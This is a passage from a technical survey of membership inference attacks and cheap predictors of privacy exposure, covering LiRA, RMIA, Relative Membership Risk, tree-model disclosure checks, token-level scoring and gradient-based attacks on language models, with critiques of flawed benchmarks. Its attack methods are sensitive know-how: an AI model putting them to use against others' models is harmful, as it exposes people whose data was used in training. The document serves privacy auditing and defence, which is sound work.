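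They trained five GPT-2 language models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 524,288 texts each. The AUC predicted LiRA's true positive rate with an RMSE of 0.018. This is encouraging, but they fitted the line to only five models and tested it on the same five, so a low error was likely. They also trained eight Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and used RMIA because LiRA would have taken too much compute. Predictions from the AUC had an RMSE of 0.024 and an *R*² of 0.86, compared with 0.055 and 0.28 for predictions from the TNR.

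In the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference, Dodd and colleagues report slightly lower errors of 0.03 for nine image architectures and 0.01 for the GPT-2 models.

Computing either statistic takes one pass through the training and test sets. For the image classifiers, this took a median of 3 seconds, against 20.6 hours of processor time to train LiRA's shadow models. For the largest GPT-2, the estimated times are about 5 hours for the pass and 932 hours for the shadow models.

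### How far to trust the fitted line

A developer with a new model has to use a slope fitted to other people's experiments. Dodd and colleagues simulated this by leaving out one architecture at a time, fitting the line to the rest, and predicting the missing results. The RMSE hardly changed, at 0.038. Leaving out a whole dataset raised it to 0.064, mainly because CIFAR-100 supplies the most exposed models, and predicting their results without it means extrapolating beyond the remaining data.

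Predicting vulnerability is harder still for a new type of task. When the line from the image classifiers was applied to models for film reviews, news articles, census data, hospital stays, shopping records, house prices and bicycle hire, the RMSE was 0.098, and the line tended to overestimate the risk. Overestimating is safer for an auditor than underestimating, but an error of almost 10 points is too large to certify a model as safe. The paper recommends refitting the slope for each type of task, which means running LiRA on at least one model of that type.

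The relationship may not be linear. An exponential curve fitted the image results better, with an RMSE of 0.02, though it has one more parameter. If that curve is right, a straight line through zero overestimates the exposure of fairly safe models and underestimates that of the most exposed ones.

Even the smallest error is large for a model with low exposure. If errors of 3.6 points are typical across the whole range, a predicted true positive rate of 5% could mean an actual rate of 2% or 8%. The slope probably also has the upward bias that Jälkö and colleagues traced to sampling from a fixed pool, since Dodd and colleagues trained their models on random halves of such a pool.

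A test set that differs from the training data can also make the TNR misleading. Suppose a hospital trains a model on last year's patients and tests it on this year's, after buying a new scanner. The test losses may be high because the images look different, and someone relying on the TNR would mistake this for memorisation.

Comparing candidate models doesn't require the slope needed to predict a percentage, because the slope is the same for every candidate and does not affect their order. Within each of the four image datasets, the architectures' rankings by TNR and by LiRA had a Spearman correlation between 0.92 and 0.95. A developer who only wants to discard her most exposed models can therefore use the TNR without calibration.

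### The number of examples per class

The size of the training set gives an indication before training begins. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, relate LiRA's success to the number of training examples per class, *S*, and the number of classes, *C*:

log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = β_S log₁₀ *S* + β_C log₁₀ *C* + β₀.

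TPR and FPR are LiRA's true and false positive rates, and the three coefficients come from a regression fitted to measured attacks.

A simplified classifier that represents each class by the average of its examples gives an expected β_S of −0.5. Adding one record to a class of *S* examples moves the average in proportion to 1/*S*, while the average's standard deviation across training sets is proportional to 1/√*S*. LiRA depends on the ratio of the movement to this standard deviation, and that ratio is proportional to 1/√*S*. The attack's excess over guessing therefore halves with four times as many examples per class and falls to a tenth with a hundred times as many.

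Tobaben and colleagues fitted the formula to a frozen vision transformer with a new last layer, trained on datasets of various sizes and attacked with 256 shadow models. The fit had an *R*² of 0.93 at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The fitted β_S was close to −0.5 at the higher false positive rates. Risk also tended to rise with the number of classes, though less regularly, whereas the analysis of the simplified classifier predicts no effect. The same coefficients predicted results for a frozen ResNet-50 with an *R*² of 0.79.

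The formula underestimates the vulnerability that Carlini and colleagues measured in models trained from scratch. Their stronger version of LiRA, which queries altered copies of each image, may explain some of the gap. But training from scratch also fits every layer to the sensitive data, and Tobaben and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for large networks trained this way. In the simplified classifier, one record's effect on the average vanishes as the class grows, but a deep network may still memorise an outlier however many ordinary examples surround it.

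Average vulnerability also falls faster than the worst case as the number of examples grows. Tobaben and colleagues measured each record's vulnerability separately on the Patch Camelyon tissue images. Three quantiles fell with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57, but the slope for the most vulnerable record was −0.27. Halving that record's excess exposure therefore takes about 13 times as many examples, compared with four times as many at a slope of −0.5.

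They then extrapolated to find how many examples per class would make a two-class model as hard to attack as differential privacy guarantees at ε = 1. At a false positive rate of 10%, protecting the average record to this level takes 160 examples per class, and protecting the most exposed record takes 7 million. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, protecting even the average record takes 19,000.

The law is useful for deciding whether a planned dataset is dangerously small. It cannot help a developer choose between models trained on the same data, because *S* and *C* are the same for all of them.

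### Relative Membership Risk

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RMR*, compare candidate models with one another. Their Relative Membership Risk uses one candidate as a reference and averages over the training records:

RMR = average of 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_target − ℓ_ref)),

where ℓ_target and ℓ_ref are the losses of the target and the reference on the same record. If the reference has a loss of 0.02 on a record, a target with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.48 and one with a loss of 0.5 scores 0.38.

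The reference should be the riskiest candidate. To find it without retraining, the developer picks a model at random and scores the others against it. If any scores above 0.5, she takes the highest-scoring model that has not yet served as the reference and repeats the comparison.

Unlike LiRA's shadow models, the reference here trained on the same records as the target, so it does not show what the loss would have been without them. For a single record, RMR ranks the candidates exactly by their losses. If the reference fits all its training records almost perfectly, RMR is close to the average of *p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the target's probability for the correct label. The measure then does little more than summarise training confidence, and it uses no test records, so a model that is confident because it has learned the task well can score as high as one that has memorised its data.

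It nevertheless performed well in tests by Bai and colleagues, who trained between 33 and 80 models per dataset, varying the regularisation and architecture. They took the highest accuracy among six attacks as each model's true risk. The table gives Pearson correlations with that risk.

| Dataset | RMR | Accuracy gap | SHAPr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (check-ins) | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
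| STL10 (photographs) | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| FMNIST (clothing images) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

When candidate models differ mainly in how strongly the developer regularised them, those with the lowest training losses are probably also the most overfitted, which would explain the high correlations. The advantage over the accuracy gap is small on the two tabular datasets and large on STL10, where the models differed little in risk. However, this test measures risk by average attack accuracy, so a model could score low and still expose a few outliers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

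### Structural measures for tree-based models

Hospitals and statistical offices often use decision trees, which sort records into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions about their features. A leaf that contains a single patient poses the same problem as a published table with a count of one. Preen and Smith (2026), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, adapt three checks that official statisticians apply to tables and regressions:

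- **Degrees of freedom:** the number of training records should exceed the number of values that define the model by at least 10.
- ***k*-anonymity:** at least *k* training records should share each output.
- **Class disclosure:** the model should not give any class a probability close to zero, since that reveals something about everyone in the group.

Their rule flags a model as risky if it fails all three checks. They compared the rule with LiRA, using 100 shadow models per attack, on 73,610 combinations of dataset, model type and training settings. Depending on how they measured LiRA's success, between 92.7% and 99.3% of the flagged models showed some vulnerability. But the rule found only 46% to 51% of all the vulnerable models, so a model that isn't flagged can't be assumed safe.

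The rule's precision is high in large part because most models counted as vulnerable. A model met that definition if it scored above zero on the chosen measure of LiRA's success, and 65% to 80% of the models that the rule did not flag also did so. Many of these scores may be due to chance. At the two low false positive rates that Preen and Smith examined, LiRA did significantly better than guessing for only 451 and 97 of the combinations. Among those significant results, flagged and unflagged models no longer differed clearly.

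Preen and Smith also tried to predict vulnerability from the training settings, which a developer can check before training a model. They learned simple rules from one set of intensive-care records and used them to predict which settings would be among the riskiest 20% on five other datasets, as measured by LiRA's AUC. Calling every setting safe would be right 80% of the time, while the rules were right on average 91% of the time for single decision trees, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost, a method that adds trees one after another.

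The risky settings let a model divide its data finely, for example through deep trees, many trees or leaves with very few records. Avoiding them usually reduced accuracy very little. For random forests on the "sick" dataset, it lowered the highest AUC among the attacks by 0.13 and the best model's own AUC by 0.005.

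## Single texts in language models

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, which is a word or word fragment, so a single text produces many losses. To rank texts by exposure, a developer has to combine these losses into one number. Most of the losses are about the same whether or not the model trained on the text.

### The average loss of a text

For a text with tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, the usual loss is the average

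ℓ = −(1/(*k* − 1)) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), summing over *t* from 2 to *k*.

JetBrains Research (2026) explains that the logarithms are there because the probability of a whole text is a product of many small numbers, which soon becomes too small to compute reliably.

Suppose a text of 50 tokens contains one unusual surname. A model trained without the text gives the surname a probability of 0.001 (a loss of 6.9), and a model trained with it gives a probability of 0.9 (a loss of 0.1). The other 48 predictions have an average loss of 3.0 in both models, so the average over the whole text is 3.08 without training on it and 2.94 with it. A text on an easier subject might average 2.5 even if the model never trained on it, so a threshold on average loss would miss the difference.

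Shadow models help, but averaging over tokens still hides much of the signal. The table shows how often an attacker would detect the text at a false positive rate of 0.1%, assuming each token's loss varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Measurement | Change due to training | Standard deviation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the surname alone | 6.8 | 0.5 | Almost 100% |
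| Average over 49 predictions | 0.14 | 0.071 | 13% |
| Average over 900 predictions | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.4% |

Length instead makes a text easier to detect when the model has memorised every token slightly. If training lowers each token's loss by 0.05, the average loss also falls by 0.05, while the noise in that average shrinks as the text gets longer. The detection rate then rises from 0.8% with 49 predictions to 46% with 900.

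Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* uses a text about Harry Potter to illustrate that memorisation also depends on context. If the text has already mentioned Harry several times, a low loss on "Potter" does not indicate that the model trained on that text.

### Near-duplicates and single passes

Web text contains many copies and near-copies. If 500 newspapers reprint an agency story and the developer leaves out one copy, the model still trains on the other 499. LiRA's "in" and "out" curves for that copy almost coincide, so the attack can't determine whether the copy was in the training data, even if the model can reproduce the story word for word.

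Large models are also often trained on each text only once. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that existing attacks did poorly on pretrained language models. According to SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, Duan, Suri and colleagues suggested that this might be due to single-pass training and the complex distribution of texts rather than a weakness of the attacks.

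A single pass also leaves no loss trace, since training produces only one loss per text. That loss is still useful because training software computes it before updating the weights, so it comes from a model that has not yet trained on the text. But the model may have been only half trained at that point, with a higher loss on every text. A developer could compare each text's recorded loss with its final loss, after allowing for the model's general improvement. The result may be noisy, as it was when Pollock and colleagues compared two losses per image.

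### LiRA on pretrained language models

Attacks that use little compute had failed, but it was still unclear whether stronger ones would work. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of texts, which held about 100 million texts in the largest experiment. They ran LiRA on the average loss, mostly with 128 shadow models.

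LiRA's AUC stayed below 70% when each model trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. The AUC ranged from 54.7% for the model with 489 million parameters to 69.9% for the one with 85 million. Doubling the number of shadow models trained on each text from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped.

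Training on the texts more than once made them easier to detect. The attack had an AUC of 62.0% against a model with 44 million parameters after one pass through its data. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained the model for two passes on half as much data, keeping the number of tokens processed the same, the AUC rose to 74.4%. With ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters reached 79.7%. These results support the suggestion that single-pass training protects texts.

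LiRA also detected more members of larger models' training sets when Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts.

### Decisions that depend on the random seed

To see how stable LiRA's decisions are for single texts, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the texts. Each model had 302 million parameters. They attacked all 127 with one set of shadow models. If LiRA flags a text on *a* of the *B* models and does not flag it on the other *b*, the flip rate is

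2*ab* / (*B*(*B* − 1)),

the chance that two randomly chosen models give different answers. They called a decision a coin flip if a statistical test could not distinguish it from one, which here means that LiRA flagged the text on between 52 and 75 of the 127 models.

The AUC hardly varied between models, at 75.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but many individual decisions did. At a false positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members had coin-flip decisions. At a rate of 0.1%, about 15.4% of the members that LiRA correctly identified on a given model had coin-flip decisions, and 42.2% had decisions that were at least highly unstable, meaning that LiRA flagged the member on between 35 and 92 of the models.

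Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct coin-flip decision does not reflect reliable inference. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a flag is still good evidence that a model trained on a text if LiRA almost never flags that text for models that didn't. All 127 models trained on the same texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether this is the case.

As with images, this instability limits how precise any predictor can be. The proportion of coin-flip decisions may differ in ordinary training, because the model was trained on only 500,000 texts, about a thirtieth of the recommended amount for its size under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

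### Late, long and unusual texts

Part of the instability probably comes from the order in which the model sees the texts during training. In a model with 140 million parameters, texts from the last batches were easier to detect than earlier ones, which the model had partly forgotten. A text that comes late in one run may come early in the next, so retraining in a new order will expose different texts.

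Hayes and colleagues also compared the 1,000 members that LiRA most confidently identified with the 1,000 members it most confidently misclassified as non-members. The exposed texts tended to be longer. They also had more tokens from outside the model's vocabulary and higher TF-IDF scores, which measure how much a text uses words that are rare in other texts. The effect of length suggests that training lowers the loss a little on many tokens, as in the second worked example, not only on one.

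A developer can find a text's position in training, its length and its TF-IDF score without querying the model. These three properties could therefore serve as predictors that take very little compute, but a comparison of the two extremes does not show what precision a ranking based on them would have.

### Exposure to LiRA and extraction

A model will not necessarily reproduce a text that LiRA can detect. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model. Only 713 were members, so LiRA made many mistakes even among its highest scores. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly.

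The highest extraction probability was about 0.7%. For most of the texts, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³, and it was no higher for members than for non-members. Exposure to LiRA showed no correlation with extraction.

The arithmetic of the average loss helps to explain this. If each of 50 tokens has a loss of 2, the model gives each token a probability of only 0.135 and the whole sequence a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. LiRA may still detect the text if its average loss would have been 2.3 had the model not been trained on it. For the model to generate all 50 tokens once in 150 attempts, the average loss has to be about 0.1.

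The reprinted agency story is the reverse case, because the model can reproduce it but LiRA can't detect that it was in the training data. Developers would overlook it if they took resistance to membership inference as proof that a text also resists extraction. They need to remove duplicates or test for extraction separately.

### Scoring single tokens

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, avoid averaging by giving each token its own score. They treat a text of *k* tokens as *k* − 1 small records, each with the preceding tokens as its features and the next token as its label. The score for token *x* is

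log(*p*_target(*x*) / *p*_ref(*x*)) + Σ *p*_ref(*z*) log(*p*_ref(*z*) / *p*_target(*z*)), summing over every token *z* in the vocabulary,

where *p*_ref is the average probability from reference models. The first term measures how much more probable the target model makes the correct token. The second measures how far its whole set of predictions has moved from those of the reference models.

For the surname, the first term is log(0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8. If the target model has reduced the probability of all other tokens by the same factor, the second term is 2.3 and the score is 9.1. A common word scores zero if both models give the same probabilities. The surname's score adds only 0.19 to the average over the 49 predictions.

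Tao and Shokri applied this to a language model fine-tuned on texts with marked passages of synthetic personal data. A text's score correlated only weakly with the average score of its private tokens, and two of the ten highest-scoring texts contained no private tokens. On average, private tokens scored slightly lower than other tokens. In news articles, by contrast, the names of people and of works of art had the highest average scores. A ranking of whole texts can therefore put texts without personal data at the top, so a developer who knows where the personal data are should score those tokens directly.

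Averaging token scores did not improve the detection of whole texts used for fine-tuning. It gave a slightly lower AUC than scoring each text as a unit in all four experiments, for example 83.6% against 84.3% on news articles after one pass. At a false positive rate of 1%, averaging did better in one experiment and worse in three.

The method normally needs reference models, but for pretrained models Tao and Shokri used a checkpoint of a small model saved after its first training step. Such a model has learned almost nothing, so it gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities. If they were exactly equal, the score would reduce to

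log *p*_target(*x*) − the average of log *p*_target(*z*) over the vocabulary,

which is the raw score of the correct token minus the average raw score. This is a kind of confidence margin that a developer can calculate from her own model. On MIMIR, a benchmark for pretrained models, it was the strongest of the attacks they compared at low false positive rates. However, they used it to separate members from non-members, and did not test whether it ranks members in the same order as LiRA.

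### Predicting memorisation early in fine-tuning

The averaging problem does not arise when a language model only has to choose a label. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma) on multiple-choice and ethics questions. They computed the loss only on the token that gives the answer. They counted a text as memorised if the natural logarithm of LiRA's likelihood ratio, from 100 shadow models, was at least 4, which means the text was at least about 55 times as likely under the "in" curve as under the "out" curve.

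Their aim was to predict memorisation before it happens:

1. Stop training when the median training loss has fallen by 95%. This took between 0.2 and 0.4 of a pass through the data.
2. Run each text through the unfinished model and keep its hidden representation, the list of numbers from which the last layer predicts the answer.
3. Measure how well the representation matches the correct label.
4. Predict that the texts with a poor match will be memorised, then decide whether to remove them, protect them or continue training.

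By this point, the model fits the easy texts but not the outliers. Dentan and colleagues confirmed that it had not yet memorised the texts it would memorise later.

They measure the match by pointwise sliced mutual information (PSMI). For a representation *r* and label *y*, it is

PSMI(*r*, *y*) = average of log[*p*(*v*·*r* | *y*) / *p*(*v*·*r*)] over random directions *v*.

Each direction reduces the representation to one number. If that number is three times as common among texts with the same label as among all texts, the direction contributes log 3 = 1.10, and if it is half as common, the direction contributes log 0.5 = −0.69. In a simplified two-class model, Dentan and colleagues prove that PSMI is positive on average for ordinary texts and zero on average for outliers with random labels. They therefore flag every text with a PSMI of zero or less, which avoids tuning a threshold but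 misses outliers that score above zero.

The table gives the results for Gemma on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The AUC here is the chance that a memorised text ranks above one that is not.

| Predictor at the early checkpoint | AUC |
|---|---|
| PSMI | 77.6% |
| Loss | 77.2% |
| Logit gap (a margin between raw scores) | 76.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance (distance from the other representations, adjusted for their spread) | Close to 50% |

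PSMI is hardly better than the loss, so the timing of the measurement seems to matter more than the choice of measure. An early loss, like the early part of a loss trace, roughly approximates the loss the model would have on a text if it had not been trained on it.

As a baseline, Dentan and colleagues adapted a method by Biderman and others, the only earlier one they considered comparable. It uses memorisation in a partly trained model to predict memorisation in the finished one. The adapted method raised few false alarms but missed too many memorised texts, and it needs shadow models. Dentan and colleagues' own method takes about two thirds of the computation of one training pass, a fiftieth of what the baseline takes.

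Averaged over five combinations of model and dataset, the zero threshold flagged 65.8% of the memorised texts and 23.3% of the others. For Llama 2 on MMLU, only 2.8% of texts were memorised. If the average rates applied there, a developer with 10,000 texts would flag about 2,450, of which 184 would be memorised. That precision of 7.5% is 2.7 times the base rate. Dentan and colleagues accept false alarms because missing a memorised text is worse for privacy. They also found that the AUC rose when they counted only the most strongly memorised texts. The method is a reasonable first filter, but a developer could not assume that the texts it flags are exposed.

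### Gradient norms with added noise

In *Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher success with the parameter gradient norm. Their attack, OR-MIA, measures the norm for the original text and for nine versions with increasing amounts of random noise. They expect members to have smaller norms that change less with added noise. A classifier trained on known members and non-members then uses the ten norms to predict whether a new text is a member.

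OR-MIA was 87% to 98% accurate on models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters. The gradient norm of the original text alone gave an accuracy of 64% to 81%, and the loss gave 51% to 62%.

The theoretical argument for small norms is weak, because at a minimum of the loss only the sum of the members' gradients has to be zero. Song and colleagues reason from this zero total that each member's gradient should be close to zero. Suppose one text continues "My favourite colour is" with "red" and another with "blue". A model minimises its total loss on the two by giving each word a probability of one half. Each text still has a large gradient, but the two cancel out.

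Length can also distort the gradient norm. If the gradients of a text's tokens point in unrelated directions, the norm of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. Ranking texts from the largest norm down would then tend to put short ones first, but Hayes and colleagues found that long texts were more exposed.

The accuracy figures come from 30 texts per class in each run. With 30 non-members, one false positive gives a false positive rate of 3.3%, so the test can't measure success at a rate of 0.1%. It also doesn't compare members with one another. Dorseuil and colleagues did rank individual texts in their 2026 tests. On a fully trained BERT, loss did better than chance, but the gradient norm did not.

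There is even less evidence for SHAP values here. Song and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues, Tao and Shokri, and Dentan and colleagues did not test them. SHAP values would also be awkward to use, because each token's prediction has its own value for every token before it, so a 50-token text would have 1,225 values to combine.

### Members and non-members that differ in date or topic

OR-MIA's results are surprising compared with those of Hayes and colleagues. Under ordinary training, LiRA did not reach an AUC of 70% even with 128 shadow models. That AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 64% if the scores of members and non-members form two bell curves of equal width. Access to gradients may explain some of the difference. SAFR AI reports that gradients and a random sample of less than 0.001% of the training data are enough to build a high-precision attack. But a flawed comparison can also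 produce high accuracy.

The usual flaw is that members and non-members come from different periods. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a released model was trained on, so researchers have treated older texts as members and texts published after training ended as non-members. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of attacks that reached AUCs of about 80% on such data. A classifier can separate the two groups by the events or products a text mentions, without any access to the model.

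In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) compared the best published attack on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, with a classifier that only counted words. The attack had an AUC of 84% and the classifier had one of 99%, so a high score on such a benchmark does not prove that an attack detects memorisation.

The objection does not apply to Hayes and colleagues, who assigned texts to training sets at random. It does not apply to MIMIR either, because its creators shuffled the texts before dividing them and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with members. Dentan and colleagues' predictor compares members only with one another, and their ground truth comes from models with known training sets.

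Song and colleagues do not explain in their main text how they chose the non-members, and they report no comparison with a classifier that ignores the model. OR-MIA is especially open to the objection because it trains a classifier on labelled members and non-members, and that classifier can exploit any difference between the two groups that affects the gradients, including length and topic. Running a word-counting classifier on the same texts would be a simple check. If it scored near 50%, OR-MIA's accuracy would be strong evidence that gradients reveal membership.

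Pooling many texts makes a hidden difference between members and non-members more likely to be mistaken for a sign of membership. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) combines weak signals from paragraphs to judge whether whole documents and datasets were used in training. If membership shifts each paragraph's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average over 1,000 independent paragraphs shifts by about three of its own standard deviations. A difference in date or topic that shifts each score by the same amount would have the same effect on the average.
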